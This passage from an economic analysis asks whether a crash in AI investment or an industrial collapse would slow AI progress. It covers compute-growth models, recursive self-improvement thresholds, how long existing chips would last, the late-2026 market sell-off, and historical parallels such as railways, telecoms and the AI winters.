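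There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the exact figures. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

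Even a modest acceleration from AI assistance would conflict with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress and that extra research labour, human or artificial, does not speed it up. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and that their forecasts apply only until one begins. But AI assistants also run on chips, so a company that could not afford more chips would have to divide the ones it had among assistants, experiments and training.

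### A forecast with a smaller slowdown

A more recent model gives a much shorter delay for the same slowdown in compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about verifying agreements to restrain AI, covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its central equation is

pace of progress = φ · (research compute)^0.5

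where φ, the productivity of research, depends on how capable AI already is. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and cutting it by three-quarters halves the pace. Compute normally doubles every six months.

Suppose AI would take 24 months to cross this period if compute kept doubling every six months. If compute grew half as fast, AI would take about 32 months, compared with 48 if the speed of progress were proportional to the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing altogether, AI would take about 52 months.

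The difference comes from how each model treats research as AI improves. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, each improvement in algorithms makes the next harder to find, so developers need more and more compute to keep up the pace. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, φ rises tenfold over the period, so the same compute produces faster and faster progress. This effectively assumes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though outside inputs stop growing.

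Neither assumption has to hold throughout AI's development. Proportionality is more plausible for 2019–2025, when compute grew steadily and people did nearly all the research. *Agreements Have a Clock* is about a later period, when AI would do much of the research. An investment crash might therefore delay progress much longer if it came before AI could do most AI research than if it came afterwards.

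## Could AI progress sustain itself without a growing economy?

If AI became good enough at improving AI, progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added another chip or researcher. This is the modern form of the claim that technology advances regardless of the economy. It is easier to test than Kurzweil's version because economists have worked out how strong this feedback would have to be. Their estimates suggest that AI hasn't reached that strength but may be approaching it.

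### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, describes a loop with two steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable with the same training compute, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Improvements also get harder to find, so the loop can either speed up or fade. With outside inputs held fixed, it speeds up if

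a + b · c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity:

- a is the percentage change in the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency when existing algorithms are 1 per cent better and AI gives no extra help.
- b is the percentage change in that yearly gain when AI is 1 per cent more capable.
- c is the percentage change in AI's capability when algorithms are 1 per cent better.

The left-hand side is the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. The threshold is one because the percentage growth rate stays the same if the yearly gain doubles when efficiency doubles, and rises if the gain more than doubles. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below one, as the growing effort behind Moore's law suggests.

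If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8, so the loop fades. If AI then becomes useful enough to researchers to double b, the total rises to 1.2 and the loop speeds up. The table shows what happens in each case if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Total elasticity | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
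| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would then fit into less than eight years, but real algorithms would reach some limit first.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and his colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In past data, gaining a point has taken roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. By the estimates they use, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 15 per cent more research effort has produced about 15 per cent more efficiency. A one-point rise in capability must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to generate the next point on its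 own.

They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A rate of 15 per cent a point would have required about a ninefold gain.

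The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4- to 2-fold. If that gain came over the same 16 points, it would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But AI has been getting more useful to researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

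The threshold is uncertain too. A newer estimate in the paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, each unit of effort would achieve about twice as much, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that AI is still short of self-sustaining acceleration is therefore reasonable but far from certain.

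Even a loop too weak to sustain itself makes a slowdown milder. In the previous section's five-year example with flat compute, a loop as strong as the 9 per cent figure implies would make algorithms about 22 times as efficient, rather than seven times, and lengthen the time horizon about fourfold, rather than 2.5-fold. That is still far short of the old trend, so at its present estimated strength the loop would give AI progress little protection if compute stopped growing.

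Companies can't yet strengthen the loop much by running more AI agents as researchers. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and his colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but they didn't run out of ideas as quickly. The experiment covered one task, and the agents' results came from a single run.

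An acceleration could also be temporary. If software already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, AI can at best double its speed. Or AI might keep improving at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code faster, without improving as quickly at anything else. That would fall short of the intelligence explosion that Good described.

### The loop that runs through revenue

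In a second loop, more capable AI earns more money, companies spend it on chips and data, and the chips and data make AI more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this to the whole economy or to a single AI company. For a company, the loop is already running. The condition for acceleration becomes

algorithm loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research > 1

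Each term measures how much of the next improvement its channel supplies. In an invented example, each point on the capabilities index raises an AI company's revenue by 5 per cent, its spending on compute rises in proportion, and compute accounts for two-thirds of its research effort. With the 9 per cent estimate, the three terms are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their total is about 1.1, so progress accelerates even though the algorithm loop would fade on its own.

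A collapse breaks the second loop where companies spend revenue on chips. Customers would have less to spend, so a better model might earn less than a worse one did the year before. AI companies also get most of the money they spend from outside investors. If investors lost confidence, companies might have to stop buying chips even while their revenue was still growing. In the example, only the algorithm loop would remain, at 0.6, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

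How long the break lasts depends on the kind of collapse. If a depression cuts revenue by a third but customers still pay more for better AI, the loop can start again from a lower level. After an industrial collapse, there would be no new chips to buy, so more revenue would not help. AI could then keep accelerating only through the algorithm loop.

### The case for a software-only intelligence explosion

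In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the algorithm loop might be enough. They assume that AI can already do all AI research. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who make the software even more efficient.

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the research makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.3 times as much research. Progress speeds up because this gain is larger than the increase in research that produced it. If r is 0.8, doubling the research makes software only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

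Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Even if that developer lost half its chips in a collapse, it could still run the equivalent of far more researchers than any company employs now.

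But the estimates of r come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. Some of the gains may have needed the additional compute, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Large training runs can also last three months or more, so a company could hardly make a year's progress in five weeks by training each new model from scratch. It would have to make training much more efficient or keep improving models it already had.

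A newer calculation doesn't assume full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Capability, in his model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, there are more and more AI researchers, but they all wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same few AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks. Both kinds of progress must therefore have returns above one:

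min(efficiency returns, capability returns) > 1

He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Of the simulations that drew values from these ranges, 49 per cent produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

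The 49 per cent is probably too high for a world with no new chips, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models.

### Can AI researchers make do with less compute?

An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. They combine the compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, in a standard formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

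research effort = (½ · K^s + ½ · L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

Suppose research labour and compute for experiments both start at 1, and AI increases labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises not quite twofold, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

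Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the first version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. An intelligence explosion on fixed compute is then possible if AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

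The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models. As models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so a company can run fewer of them. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments, and an explosion on fixed compute would require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

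Neither result is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year put experiments at 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs at only 10 per cent. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. When they calculated the price of compute another way, σ in the first result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

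Better data or better experiments might settle the question. If researchers can predict what will work in the largest models from runs a thousandth of the size, a fixed stock of chips allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs.

Compute might also limit the loop through training, since many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the point with a deliberately extreme model:

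capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100, and capability then stays at 10,000. If a collapse cuts T to 50, the ceiling falls to 2,500. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If they were limited to existing chips, they might look for algorithms that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories do now.

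### Fixed inputs and falling inputs

Self-sustaining acceleration would not necessarily make AI independent of the economy, although the debate often treats it that way. The condition for such acceleration assumes that the number of chips and researchers stays constant, but in a collapse that number would fall.

A high σ protects research from a shortage of one input, but not from a shortage of all of them. Suppose that in the earlier example, after AI has increased research labour 100-fold, a company loses half of its compute for experiments. Research effort falls by about 5 per cent if σ is 2, and by half if σ is 0.5. But AI researchers also run on chips, and if the company loses half of those too, research effort falls by half in both cases.

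A simple extension of the condition shows how much loss the loop could stand. Let E be the total elasticity, A algorithmic efficiency, Z the stock of chips and researchers, and k a constant, and suppose that losing half of Z cuts the pace of progress by half:

growth rate of A = k · Z · A^(E − 1)

If the collapse halves Z once and Z then stays the same, the loop continues, but each doubling takes twice as long. With E at 1.2, the infinite series of doublings would take about fifteen years instead of less than eight.

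If Z keeps shrinking, progress continues to accelerate only while

(E − 1) · growth rate of A > rate at which Z shrinks

If E is 1.2 and efficiency triples every year, a growth rate of 1.1 on the logarithmic scale used here, the left side is 0.22. If chips and staff shrink by 10 per cent a year, the right side is about 0.11, so progress still speeds up. But if the collapse destroys two-thirds of the chips and jobs before that annual decline begins, progress falls to a third of its old pace and the left side to about 0.07, which is less than 0.11. Progress then slows, which weakens the loop and slows progress further, until the losses are stopped.

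An AI industry that was already accelerating quickly could survive a gradual loss of chips but fail after a sudden one. The faster AI is improving when a collapse begins, the greater the loss the industry can withstand.

These calculations make the optimistic assumption that E stays constant. If complementary inputs run short, a more capable AI may have too few chips to test its ideas, and E may fall below one.

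### How long would existing chips last?

After an industrial collapse, AI would have to run on the chips in existing data centres, since nobody could replace the supply chain quickly. The most common AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the most pessimistic estimate of their working life, quoting an unnamed Google specialist who expected them to last one or two years under heavy use, and three at most.

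*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, traces this claim to an anonymous investor who posted the quotation on Twitter. Goedecke says it apparently came from a paid interview in which the specialist had an incentive to sound certain. However, Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

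The best data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses failure times for more than 30,000 of its GPUs and how a chip's position affected them. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, so the lowest chips stayed coolest. Goedecke reports that over 95 per cent of the chips in the lowest section survived three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent of the best-placed chips in that section still worked, as did more than 60 per cent of the worst-placed.

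If 60 per cent of chips survive six years, about 8 per cent fail each year, and half would still work after about eight years. Modern AI chips draw more power and may wear out sooner. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days, and faults in their memory caused another 72. That is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips failing each year, although some presumably worked again after a restart or repair.

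Many shorter estimates measure how long hardware keeps its economic value rather than how long it physically lasts. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports an investment firm's view that AI hardware may be worthless in as little as three years. The experts in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expected chips to be useful for training large models for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years after that. Owners replace old chips largely because new ones do more with the same electricity. If nobody were making new chips, the old ones would stay valuable for as long as they worked.

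Repairs would be a more urgent problem than replacements. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs. If 9 per cent of GPUs failed each year, and a single failure disabled the whole server, more than half of the servers would be idle within a year. A technician could prevent most of this loss by moving working chips from some broken servers into others.

Large training runs are particularly vulnerable to hardware failures because they need thousands of chips to work together. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyses two and a half years of GPU errors and estimates that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to allow for failures. Running a finished model is easier because each copy needs far fewer chips.

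If electricity became scarce but didn't run out, data centres could run only their most efficient chips. Nvidia's B100 uses twice as much power as the A100 but does five times as much work, according to figures Goedecke quotes. A data centre with both could lose half its electricity but much less than half its computing power by switching off the A100s first.

If an industrial collapse began after AI could sustain its own acceleration, the existing chips might therefore last long enough. Chan and colleagues think progress could become ten times as fast within a year and a half. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 87 per cent would still work at the end of that period, provided that people kept the power on and repaired the servers. If AI still needed five more years of progress before it could sustain its own acceleration, over a third of the chips would have failed by then,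 and progress would have slowed in the meantime. Even a successful software-only explosion would eventually reach the limit of what better software could do with the remaining chips, and the AI would then need people or robots to build new ones.

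## What would a crash in AI investment do?

A crash in AI investment would quickly slow the growth of compute, but the world's stock of AI chips probably wouldn't shrink for several years. By early December 2026 no such crash had happened. Share prices had fallen far and many lenders had pulled back, but the companies that buy the most chips were still spending at a record rate.

### The sell-off of late 2026

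American technology shares peaked on 6 October 2026. By 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, had briefly fallen 20 per cent below its record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Chip shares had lost 43 per cent since June.

Several pieces of bad news came close together. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2007, which made it more expensive to borrow for data centres. Voters in November's midterm elections then backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). In December investors learned that OpenAI's sales had stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)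 puts its annualised revenue, projected from recent sales, at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's target.

The rest of the American economy was weak but showed no clear sign of recession. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, while unemployment fell to 4 per cent, largely because people left the workforce. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that month, which central banks rarely do in a recession.

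The economist Paul Krugman wrote in November that shares in the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had fallen 27 per cent from their peak. He doesn't claim to know whether AI is a bubble. If it is, he thinks its bursting will "almost surely" cause a recession, probably worse than the one that followed the technology boom of the 1990s. He expects the recovery from such a recession to be slow, with high unemployment for several years.

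AI investment is large enough that a crash could plausibly cause a recession. NDTV cites an estimate by Bloomberg Economics that AI-related investment accounted for half of America's roughly 2 per cent growth over the previous year. If that investment stopped growing, growth would fall to about 1 per cent. If it fell by as much as it had risen, growth would stop, even before unemployed builders and poorer shareholders cut their spending. Debt could make the downturn worse. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* notes that companies relied less on debt in the dot-com boom, which helped keep the following recession mild. By contrast, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

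Others think investors are only becoming more selective. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist who says markets are starting to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches". Sales figures support this view. 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue grew by 39 per cent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 per cent at Microsoft's and 103 per cent at Google's. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering ever. Its shares briefly fell below the offer price but were 45 per cent above it by 3 December, which suggests that investors have not given up on AI.

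The selective-investor view also fits companies' behaviour so far. Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. The only cut was $5 billion at Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries.

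PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November Bank of America survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies and found that none planned to cut their AI budget, but it asked them between May and July, before the worst of the sell-off.

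### Who could keep spending?

The most exposed companies are the neoclouds, which buy AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rent them out. CoreWeave, one of the biggest, owed about $47 billion at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). In late November its bonds yielded almost 18 per cent. At that rate, a new loan of $10 billion would cost $1.8 billion a year in interest.

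*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying lenders have "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk has a financial interest here, since his company SpaceX also borrows to buy chips and might pick up its rivals' assets cheaply. But CoreWeave's borrowing costs are consistent with what he says.

OpenAI would also struggle without outside money. It has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If that $130 billion was all cash and its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year for four years, it would have $330 billion. Even if it spent all of that on computing, it could pay for only 44 per cent of what it had promised. Anthropic has higher revenue, smaller losses and the money from its share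 offering, so it could probably last longer without new investment.

The largest technology companies can pay for most of their investment themselves. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and invested $556.9 billion. Without outside money or savings, they would have had to invest 2.5 per cent less, or about 9 per cent less if they had kept paying dividends.

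But the gap is growing. In their latest quarter the five companies spent $230.4 billion, and their operations brought in enough to cover all but 14 per cent of it. Bank of America expects a similar shortfall in 2027, with hyperscalers investing $1,163 billion and running $163 billion short of cash. If they could invest only what their operations brought in, they would still have a trillion dollars to invest, which is more than in 2026.

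That calculation assumes their customers keep paying, and some of those customers depend on investors. Microsoft got about 11 per cent of its revenue in the September quarter from OpenAI. Oracle has a contract with OpenAI worth roughly $300 billion and has borrowed heavily to fulfil it. If OpenAI couldn't pay, these companies would have less cash just when borrowing was hardest.

Profitable companies might also choose to cut AI spending. On 14 September, two days after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 per cent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. But shareholders can't easily force a cut at Meta or Alphabet, because the founders control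 most of the votes. If the founders believe that superhuman AI is close, they may keep spending through a crash that would ruin their competitors.

### Which projects would go first?

A crash would probably first stop the projects that lenders are already wary of. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) says loans for buying chips have suffered most, because investors fear the chips will become useless before borrowers repay the loans. The investment firm KKR avoids data centres in remote places because they would be hard to reuse after their leases ended. One fund turned down a project because the customer could leave if construction ran more than three months late.

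The data centres most at risk are therefore half-built ones in remote places, owned by small companies without a firmly committed customer. A crash may affect training more than everyday use of AI, because developers often put training centres in remote places where land and electricity are cheap. Training doesn't need to happen near the model's users.

Some of these projects would have been late anyway. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a count of at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval in 2026. Electricity and permit problems contributed, as well as financial ones. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for the coming year to open on time, and about 50 per cent two years ahead, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre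 deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that lenders in Asia paused billions of dollars of data-centre loans in November because of new American restrictions on chip exports. If a crash mainly stopped projects that were already in trouble, it would reduce compute by less than the list of cancellations suggested.

### How long would compute keep growing?

Spending would not fall as fast as share prices, because companies have already ordered so much. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). It had another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. Alphabet expects to invest over $300 billion in 2027, so the purchases could equal about three years of investment at that rate, though some may not be for equipment. Oracle doesn't expect its investment to fall until its 2029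 financial year.

Companies can get out of some of these promises. In September, Oracle issued a notice that would let it postpone payments if a large data centre in New Mexico was late. A chipmaker might also prefer to delay an order rather than sue one of its best customers.

The stock of chips could keep growing for some time after purchases fell. The table extends the earlier example, in which purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and each chip lasts five years. It shows the stock of chips, valued at purchase price, as a percentage of the stock when the crash begins.

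| Yearly purchases after the crash | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 159 | 216 | 267 | 303 | 303 |
| Fall by half | 129 | 155 | 176 | 182 | 152 |
| Fall by 80 per cent | 111 | 119 | 121 | 109 | 61 |
| Stop | 98 | 95 | 85 | 61 | 0 |

If chip purchases fell by 80 per cent, the stock of chips would still grow for three years. It would then shrink quickly as the chips from the last years of the boom wore out. A two-year crash would therefore do much less harm than a five-year one.

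Slower growth would still matter. Before the crash in this example, the stock was growing by 150 per cent a year. If purchases fell by half, it would grow by only 29 per cent in the first year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute, so progress would slow long before any chips wore out. (Better chips would help somewhat, because each dollar would buy more computing than before.)

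### Bargains for the survivors

Companies that survived a crash could rent or buy computing cheaply. Feeley reports that the price of renting an H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023, fell by about 57 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025, during the boom. Prices might fall faster if bankrupt neoclouds had to sell their assets. If the price of computing halved and a company kept two-thirds of its budget, it could rent a third more computing than before.

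These sales could give the leading developers more chips, though they would not increase the world's total. Suppose that five developers each have a fifth of the available chips and two of them fail. If the other three share the failed developers' chips equally, each has 67 per cent more than before. They could train larger models, although fewer groups would be trying different ideas.

Second-hand chips scattered across many sites would be less useful for large training runs, which need fast connections between chips. Researchers could still run smaller experiments on them, but only if the chips had power. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik* (2026), Musk expects processors to pile up unused in data centres that nobody has the money to finish. Feeley argues that buyers will therefore pay most for sites that already have electricity.

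### Railways and fibre-optic cables

People who expect an AI crash to do little lasting harm often point to the railways. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest technology bubble in history, relative to the size of the economy. Investors lost a great deal of money, but almost all the new lines were used, because fares and freight charges covered their running costs. The crash also did not seriously harm the major banks, so it did little damage to the wider economy.

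The American railway boom ended worse, in a collapse that set off the Panic of 1873 and a long depression. American companies laid roughly 7,400 miles of new track in 1871 but only about 1,700 in 1875, and construction didn't pass its old peak until about 1881. Trains kept running on the existing lines, but the network grew much more slowly for years. The American bust is the better warning for AI, because AI progress depends most on how fast compute grows.

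In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. They believed that Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, but according to Odlyzko it was only doubling, so the cable they laid for one year's growth was enough for about 3.3 years. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90 per cent or more of their peak value. The cables stayed in the ground, and the ducts around them last for decades.

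Some research capacity didn't survive. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, shed most of its staff. Its Canadian competitor Nortel never fully recovered and went bankrupt in 2009. The Internet kept growing, but the companies that had paid for much of the research behind it had shrunk or disappeared.

An AI bust could be larger than the American railway bust or the Internet and telecoms bust. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts peak investment at 1.1 per cent of US GDP for the Internet and telecoms, 2.2 per cent for railways and 3.6 per cent for AI.

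Chips also age much faster than railways or ducts. Transformer reports that companies may expect AI data centres to last only three to five years. If AI companies made the same forecasting mistake as the cable companies, the demand they expected next year would take 3.3 years to arrive, and by then much of the useful life of the chips bought to meet it would be over. Microsoft now spends about 75 per cent of its capital budget on short-lived equipment such as chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). That leaves at most about a quarter for buildings, power connections and other assets of the kind that survived earlier busts.

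Another problem, which the economist Shane Greenstein raises in *Transformer*, is that AI data centres are bad at storing files and at most other ordinary work, and many are too far from users to respond quickly. But this matters more to a creditor looking for a new tenant than to AI researchers, who can still use the chips for their intended purpose. The old chips would also stay competitive for longer if the bust delayed better ones, and developers would still have the boom's best models and methods.

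### The AI winters

AI funding has already collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. The first began in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticized the field in a report for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at most universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the field's early work, also cut AI funding.

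The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Companies sold expensive computers called Lisp machines to run them. That market collapsed in 1987 because ordinary computers could by then do the same work for less. DARPA cut its AI funding again soon afterwards. Many AI companies closed, the Lisp machines became nearly worthless, and some researchers stopped describing their work as AI.

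The ideas survived the second AI winter. In 1986 researchers had popularised backpropagation, the method that developers still use to train neural networks, and a few people kept working on it throughout the winter. The LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, appeared in 1997.

Computers also kept improving through both winters because businesses and households were paying for them. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after its developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. More money for AI in the 1990s might not have produced that result much sooner. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a budget ten times larger buys about as much computing as the original budget will buy five years later.

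Today, the AI industry could not rely on other customers in the same way to fund better chips. NDTV reports that Nvidia's yearly revenue has grown from about $27 billion to an estimated $410 billion in four years, and AI accounts for most of the increase. Video game players could not replace those sales. A crash in AI investment would therefore reduce the money available for designing better chips, whereas the AI winters did not. This is a strong reason to expect a crash to slow AI more than a similar funding cut did in the 1980s.

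### Would governments step in?

If investors stopped funding AI, governments might fund it instead, especially if they believed it would decide future wars. Military funding greatly advanced computing during the Second World War. In 2025, the US government bought about 10 per cent of the struggling chipmaker Intel, partly for national security reasons.

Replacing all the private money would be very expensive. The American space programme cost about 0.7 per cent of GDP at its peak in the 1960s, and Parekh's figure for AI investment is about five times that share.

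But a government could keep the most advanced research going for far less. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a next-generation training run could cost up to $10 billion. One estimate for OpenAI suggests that the experiments behind a run take nine times as much compute as the run itself. If both figures hold, the total would be up to $100 billion, about a tenth of annual US military spending. Using idle data centres would lower the cost further.

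Whether a government would pay probably depends on why the crash happened. If investors pulled out because interest rates were too high, AI would be as useful to an army as before, and cheaper. If they pulled out because AI had stopped improving, officials might lose interest too. DARPA, which funds research for the US military, cut AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s after disappointing results.

Political opposition could also limit government spending on AI. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Voters who oppose data centres might object even more if their taxes paid for them. China's government faces less of this pressure, so it may find it easier to keep spending. Government researchers would probably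 also concentrate on weapons, intelligence and hacking, and keep their results secret, which could slow progress elsewhere.

### Would a recession speed up automation?

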